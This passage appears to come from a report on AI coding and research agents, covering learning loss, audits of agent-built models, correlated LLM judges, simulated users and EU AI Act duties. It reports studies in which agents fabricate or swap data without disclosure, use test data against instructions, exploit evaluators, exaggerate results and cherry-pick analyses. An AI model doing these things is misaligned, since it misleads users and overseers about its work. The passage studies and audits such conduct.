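| Had it write the code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
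| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Participants who asked for explanations or about concepts learned much more than those who handed everything over to the AI, and took only a few minutes longer. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. But the groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked these questions may have been better learners to begin with. The randomized comparison shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, but not that a person who switched to asking about concepts would gain 26 points.

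The tasks lasted less than an hour, and the participants were told to finish as quickly as possible and had no need to use Trio again. In a real job, they might have studied it more carefully or been under even more pressure to hurry.

### When an agent edits the code

Users of a chat assistant must ask for something specific and put the answer in the right place. Shen and Tamkin expected agents, which require less of this, to harm learning more. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a related question with 54 computer science students, who built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code, mostly without being able to see it.

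| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is the purpose of this part? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

On the question about two equivalent pieces, the agent users did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they barely recognized their own program. They could still predict the effect of a change as well as the others, perhaps because they knew how the game behaved.

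Next, everyone had to add features with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent users gained 18 percentage points from starting with a better program but lost 20 from understanding it less well. A clinic that has an agent build its first predictor could likewise end up with a good program and little idea how to extend it, although it would normally still have the agent to help.

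Students who reviewed the agent's changes and accepted them one file at a time scored 78 per cent on the questions, compared with 62 per cent for those who let changes through automatically, but they also knew more web programming beforehand. They still scored below the chatbot group's average. Students knew that they understood less with the agent, but they preferred it anyway.

Other research mostly supports this. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming courses, about two-thirds of which reported that students relied on the agents too much and learned superficially. However, *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an experiment in which a code generator did not harm the learning of 69 children and teenagers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and finds that signs of replacing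 practice with AI were associated with slower improvement, except among users who had made the rosters of elite contests.

The closest evidence on people who analyse data but are not programmers is an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin. Consultants without technical training did data-science tasks better with AI, but lost the advantage when they no longer had it. For this reason, Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton.

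### Three ways to lose understanding

People can fail to acquire a skill, lose one they had, or keep their skills and still not know why a particular system works as it does.

| Loss | Example in a clinic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never acquiring a skill | A new analyst has agents build every predictor and never learns to spot leakage | Short randomized experiments with programmers and students |
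| Losing a skill through disuse | An experienced analyst delegates for years and can no longer spot it | Inferred from other work |
| Nobody knows the reasons for a design | The analyst leaves, and nobody can explain why the program skips certain patients | Inferred from individual projects |

Shen and Tamkin's experiment shows that participants acquired less skill in Trio. Shen and Tamkin write of an "erosion" of skills, but the participants had never used Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. It is uncertain whether the effect holds outside the laboratory. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover millions of people but do not show what they learned.

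None of these studies measured whether people lose skills through disuse. Researchers would have to follow people who once built models by hand and test them again after years of delegating the work. Shen and Tamkin cite a paper on doctors by Macnamara and colleagues that raises the possibility that skills decay without the person noticing. METR had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI, which shows that they strongly prefer using it but not that they have forgotten how to work without it.

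The reasons for a design can be lost even if everyone stays skilled. Years later, someone might find SAHELI's shortcut for the 12-week wait in the code, take it for a mistake and correct it, which would make the program slow again. The people who wrote the shortcut know why it is there. If an agent had written it, the reason might have been recorded only in a log that nobody kept, or not recorded at all.

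Working with agents can also preserve knowledge, because they need written instructions. Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* and found that people were learning new skills with AI and guiding it by writing down things they had previously just known. The Bun rewrite's guide to translating Zig into Rust and the documents DDAP saves are records of this kind. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company's staff interpret tests of product changes. Staff often ask the agents what a measure includes, which only a few specialists used to know, and the agents spread this knowledge faster than they spread the specialists' judgement.

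Written reasons can be wrong, though. The agent that built the X-ray model justified its threshold with an argument for the opposite choice. A record is more reliable if it shows which person made a decision and what they knew at the time.

### Interfaces that keep people involved

Some designers make the user do part of the work. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) tests an "Explanation Gate", which requires beginners to explain in their own words how AI-written code works before they can accept it. According to the paper, the gate restored their understanding without significantly slowing them down.

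CoAutoML shows why users may resist such a step. One participant wanted to create test cases by clicking on rows instead of retyping them. The participant who noticed the hard-working student with the poor result thought they would have missed it if there had been a button. Starkova and Howley are considering adding an example case automatically, which would save time but also give users less reason to look at the data.

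Longer explanations from the AI do not replace this effort. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. It also cites a study of 22 analysts, in which how they checked AI-generated analyses depended on their background. Those comfortable with code read the code, while others preferred explanations in plain language or went back to the original data.

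A scheduling coordinator would therefore gain little from answering questions about Python at a gate. The questions could instead be about the clinic, such as when staff fill in a particular column or which of two patients should be higher on the list. The coordinator can answer these, and the answers might reveal a wrong assumption in the program. None of these studies tested a gate of this kind.

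### Relying on tools one could not build

The hospital in Zurich depends on MRI scanners that its schedulers could not build or repair, and nobody considers this a problem. By the same argument, a clinic shouldn't need to understand XGBoost to use a no-show predictor. The argument is sound where failures are visible and someone else can repair them. A faulty scanner usually produces images that look wrong to a radiologist, and the manufacturer has engineers who know the model. A predictor meets these conditions for some failures and not for others:

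| What goes wrong | How staff would find out | Who could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | There is no list that morning | Any programmer or coding agent |
| The list includes patients who have already cancelled | Callers notice within a day | A coding agent, once a caller explains the problem |
| The model relies on a column that staff fill in only after the appointment | The list looks normal but catches fewer missed appointments than the test score promised | Someone who knows when staff fill in the column |
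| The calls do not change who comes | Only by comparison with similar patients who got no call | Nobody, by changing the model alone |

Agents strengthen the argument when failures are visible. A clinic that once waited months for a programmer can now describe the fault to an agent and get a new version the same day. If rebuilding is easy, it also matters less whether anyone understands the old code. The students who couldn't recognize their own program would be no worse off if they could always have the agent write another.

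The argument is weaker for a predictor that exists in only one place. Thousands of hospitals use the same scanners, so engineers learn their typical faults, but a model that an agent built for one clinic has no such history. Repairing it also takes much knowledge from outside machine learning, such as what the clinic counts as a missed appointment. If the person who chose the two-day rule has left, an agent can rewrite the program in an afternoon, but somebody at the clinic has to choose the definition again.

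## What it takes to check a system an agent has built

When an agent delivers a predictor, the test score and message that come with it may not reveal the predictor's faults. Much of the research on finding such faults concerns "AI scientists", agents that carry out whole machine-learning studies and write the papers. These agents also build and test models, so they can make the same mistakes as an agent working for a clinic.

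### Four traps for automated researchers

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: picking easy benchmarks, leaking test data, choosing flattering measures of success, and reporting only the best results. To rule out memorized answers, they invented a task in which each example is a row of coloured shapes. A hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether the correct answer is "accept" or "reject". Because the researchers controlled the rule, the data and the labels, they could design a separate test for each fault.

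In a test of how agents choose benchmarks, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 were shown 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with meaningless names and the best known score on each, and asked to pick four. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty. In 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 made 47 per cent of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 per cent when it could not see the scores.

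To detect leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. Even a model that has learned the rule perfectly will then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score suggests that the system has seen the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97 to 100 per cent in four of 20 runs, but this was because it had replaced the researchers' data with a smaller sample or with data it made up, not because it had looked at the answers. Its papers did not always mention the replacement.

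The test of how systems choose measures of success gave them two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Wrong labels in the test data lowered the score on one of them. Neither system consistently picked the version with the higher score, but their choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which its score was lower. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of either version in 16 of 40 runs.

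The last trap exposed the clearest fault. Both systems compare finished experiments and choose one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A sound procedure would still choose the same experiment, because test scores should not affect the choice.

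| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

### What auditors find in the logs

A reader of the finished paper could hardly have noticed any of this. For each fault, Luo and colleagues gave an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects, half of which had the fault. They had planted some of the faults, for instance by changing the code so that the training data included the test set.

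| What the auditor received | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

When given only the paper, the LLM did no better than chance. Adding logs and code helped most with leakage, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5 to 80.0 per cent. This is because an auditor with the code can see which data the program reads.

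Newer models do much better if the records are in good order. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars, falsified 25 of them and asked GPT-5.6-Sol to find the false ones. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the full records and 0.268 with only the report. Scores were lower on two other systems, whose logs were less orderly. In one case, the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and the researchers had deleted the warning about this from the report. All three auditors missed this. The evidence was in the logs, but scattered across separate experiments.

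Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and only 1 of their 21 findings matched a planted error. The other four could also question an LLM that had access to the full records, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. The groups were very small, and the researchers were testing their own record-keeping system. But the system also proved useful in their own work, when an auditor discovered that an agent had downloaded test data against instructions. The researchers went back to the last clean version, blocked the download and repeated the later rounds.

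Ordinary coding agents need the same scrutiny. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 runs by agents such as Claude Code and Codex on 50 research tasks, ten of them from MLE-bench. Its LLM detector found breaches of research integrity in 299 runs, with an average of 13 per run. On 60 other runs that experts had annotated, 87 per cent of the detector's findings were correct, and it found 83 per cent of the breaches the experts had marked.

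More than half of the findings were misdescribed work or exaggerated results. One agent, identifying plant diseases in photographs, repeated its selection of models on 40 resampled versions of the data. It reported that the models it chose had been selected in more than 90 per cent of these versions. Only one of them had, while two others had been selected in 63 and 55 per cent, and the agent had added a fourth later without repeating the analysis. The predictor may still have been accurate, but a user would have been misled about how stable the choice of models was.

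In 88 per cent of the MLE-bench runs, agents let test data influence their models or exploited the way the evaluator worked. The researchers had deliberately left the test answers accessible and told the agents not to use them, so the figure would probably be lower if the agents had no access to the answers.

People rarely do such audits by hand. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours tracing one AI scientist's code and logs, which took almost as much effort as the original research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts comment that human reviewers seldom open a paper's code, but that AI reviewers did and found errors.

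How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends partly on its instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Code caught 73 per cent of subtle planted errors in machine-learning papers when it followed a structured procedure, and 34 per cent when it reviewed freely. Missing information is harder to detect than a wrong number. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

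### Why the best of many scores is too high

Selective reporting inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose an agent builds 100 models, each of which would be right 80 per cent of the time in use, and tests them on the same 200 cases. Some will do better than 80 per cent by luck, and the agent keeps the one with the highest score. If the models' errors are independent, the winner's score will be about:

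p + z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is how many standard deviations the best of 100 random results typically lies above the average, about 2.5. The standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, so the winner will appear to be right about 87 per cent of the time. On 200 new cases, its expected accuracy is 80 per cent.

With 5,000 cases, the winner would seem only 81.4 per cent accurate. Models from the same agent also tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the effect. If all 100 models failed on the same 40 cases, each would score 80 per cent and none would win by luck.

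This helps explain why Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little inflation in ordinary agent work. Their agents worked on eight tasks, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. The researchers condensed the successful approaches into notes of at most a few dozen words and gave each note to a fresh agent with no access to the validation data. The models these agents built did almost as well, so the gains had not come from quirks of the validation set. When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

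Bertran and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard. They told the agent only whether its new model beat the best one so far, without giving the score. Agents did at least as well with this limited feedback as with full scores.

Clinics and factories often have far fewer than 5,000 test cases. The hip-fracture study had about 520 patients in its test set, and one of the industrial datasets covers three milling cutters. Even in machine-learning competitions, the validation score is an imperfect guide to the test score. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents would have raised their medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points if they had chosen their final entry by its test score.

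Agents can select which conclusions to report, as well as which models to use. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposite beliefs about four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The two sides came to systematically different conclusions, yet an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the reported analyses. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reported analyses, and a majority of reviewers passed 78 per cent of those.

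One such analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A nonprofit that hopes to show its funder that phone calls work could get a favourable analysis cheaply, perhaps without realizing that the agent had chosen it over others. Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with the full range of results from reasonable analyses. This requires the agent to log the analyses it rejected or other agents to repeat the work.

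### How many bad systems pass a check

In the tests on industrial machines, 8.6 per cent of the strongest agent's runs delivered a predictor worse than a simple baseline. At that rate, if a company had 1,000 predictors, 86 would be bad. A check that caught 70 per cent of the bad ones and rejected no good ones would accept about 940 predictors, of which about 26, or 2.7 per cent, would be bad.

Real checks also reject some good work. The table adds the error rates of Luo and colleagues' auditor only as an illustration, because they come from research papers and an older LLM.

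| Check | Bad predictors accepted | Good predictors rejected | Share of accepted predictors that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 0 | 8.6% |
| Catches 70%, no false alarms | 26 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Catches 78.3%, flags 30% of good ones | 19 | 274 | 2.8% |

The auditor in the last row would flag 341 predictors, four-fifths of them good. If the company discards them all, it loses more than a quarter of its good predictors. Having people review them instead would take about five reviews for each bad predictor found.

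A second check of the first kind would reduce the share of bad predictors from 2.7 to 0.8 per cent if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. If it missed the same bad predictors, the share would not change.

### Judges that share the builder's mistakes

The cheapest second check is another LLM. Researchers often use LLMs as judges to grade the work of other models, and some use several and take a vote. This helps less than the number of judges suggests, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

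k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine LLMs, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test. Adding more equally correlated judges would barely help, since even a thousand would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

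The builder and the judge can share errors too. As *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and models designed for grading made mistakes in the same places.

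Review by the same LLM can still be useful. In the Bun rewrite, Claude found real faults in code Claude had written, though these were faults that a reviewer can detect from the code alone. If one session of an LLM assumes that the clinic knows the status of a text message before the appointment, a second session may well assume the same. A model from another company might not, but it has no more information about the clinic.

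An organization could measure how good its judge is by planting faults in a working predictor, such as a column that reveals the outcome, and counting how many the judge finds. It should also include sound versions to count false alarms. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that judges share.

### What each check needs

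The cases so far suggest a rough division of the work. A program can check anything that has a definite answer in the files. An LLM can compare the report with the logs, as long as a person confirms what it flags. Somebody who knows the field has to judge what the data mean. Checking how well the system will perform in future requires data collected after it was finished or from somewhere else.

| Question | How to check | What it needs |
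|---|---|---|
| Does the program run, and does it give the same score again? | Rerun it on a clean computer | Automated test |
| Does the same patient appear in both training and test data? | Compare the patient numbers | Automated test |
| Do the numbers in the report match the logs? | LLM audit | Complete logs and a person to confirm the findings |
| When does each value enter the database? | Go through the columns with the staff who fill them in | Domain expert |
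| Does a pattern come from how someone collected the data, like the shared fault schedule in the ventilation units? | Ask the people who collected them | Domain expert |
| Is a missed case worse than a false alarm? | Compare what happens to people in each case | Domain expert |
| Will it work next month or at another hospital? | Run it there without acting on its output | New data |
| Do the resulting calls or repairs help? | Compare with a group that does not get them | New data from a trial |

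Testing on new data still takes an expert, because somebody has to know which data would expose a shortcut such as the shared fault schedule. If other people will maintain the program, they also have to judge whether they would merge the code.

### Simulated people

New data take time to collect, so it is tempting to test on simulated people instead, such as the mothers played by LLMs in the 2024 proposal.

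In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well LLMs can imitate particular people. They gave an LLM each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies.

| What the LLM knew about the person | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no LLM | 0.629 | 0.00 |
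| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers score 0.629, so the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Adding the 500 answers to age, sex, income and similar facts barely improved the LLM's accuracy. The LLM did somewhat better on group averages, but its typical error there was still slightly larger than the error from asking ten real people.

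Simulated people are especially unreliable for comparing groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers from four LLMs with real survey answers from the United States and 63 other national samples. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated ones. The LLMs exaggerated differences between groups two- to fourfold, and the larger models were no better. The LLMs misidentified the group most worth targeting in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. A nonprofit that used such a simulation to decide whether to favour women with little education could easily see a large difference that doesn't exist.

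Both studies measured answers to questions, which may be easier or harder to predict than whether someone picks up the phone. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how simulated and real users behaved with AI agents. Even for users in the United States, where the researchers expected the closest match, the simulation underestimated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

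A simulation can also predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. *What People Almost Did* (2026) gives the example of two pregnant women who miss the same automated health call, one because she shares a phone and the other because she distrusts the caller. A simulation that predicted both missed calls but attributed them to the same cause would still mislead the programme, because the first woman needs another way to receive the message and the second needs a reason to trust it.

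Simulated people are more useful for finding faults than for estimating benefits. Testing a scheduler on a thousand invented mothers, some with missing phone numbers, changed due dates or twins, could reveal that it crashes or calls the same woman every week, even if none of the mothers behaves realistically. Simulated people can also help narrow a long list of designs. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a case study on digital health, recommends testing the promising designs on real behaviour afterwards.

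### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of these checks are becoming legally required. The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, a term that includes anyone who has such a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. A hospital that has an agent build a predictor can therefore be the predictor's provider, even if nobody there wrote any code.

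Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain safety laws. According to the National Law Review, these products include medical devices. In July 2026, an amendment postponed the duties to these dates. A program that only decides which patients to remind of an appointment would probably not be high-risk, but one that predicts deaths after surgery and guides treatment might count as a medical device.

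Three of the duties concern what an agent does while it builds a system:

- **Documentation.** The provider has to describe how it developed the system, including any outside tools, and explain the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is meant to optimize.
- **Testing.** The provider has to test the system before use, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and keep dated and signed reports.
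- **Human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it.

An agent's run produces much of the necessary evidence, but some has to come from people.

| Duty | What to keep from the run | What people have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The instructions, the name and version of the LLM and scaffold, a copy of the data, the full log, and every version tried with its score | Who chose the target and the measure of success, and why |
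| Testing | The final code, the software it needs, the random seeds and the test output | The pass mark, set before the test, and evidence that the agent had no access to the test data |
| Human oversight | Error rates at the chosen threshold, results for each group of patients and known weaknesses | Who reviews the predictions, when to ignore them and who can switch the system off |

Checking a system an agent has built would take more than the finished program. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that code is insufficient without the data, scripts and software needed to repeat the result. Of the 24 research agents it examined, code had been released for 83 per cent, but random seeds or logs for only 38 per cent.

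The organization has to save these records during the run, because if it starts the agent again a year later, it may get a different model, and the company behind the LLM may have withdrawn the old version. The Act requires providers to keep the documentation for ten years after the system enters service. Logs can contain rows of patient data that the agent printed, so a hospital has to protect them as carefully as the patient records.

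The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on several of these requirements, including risk management, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. An agent can draft the documentation, but the provider is responsible for its contents, including any faulty reasoning like the X-ray agent's argument for its threshold.
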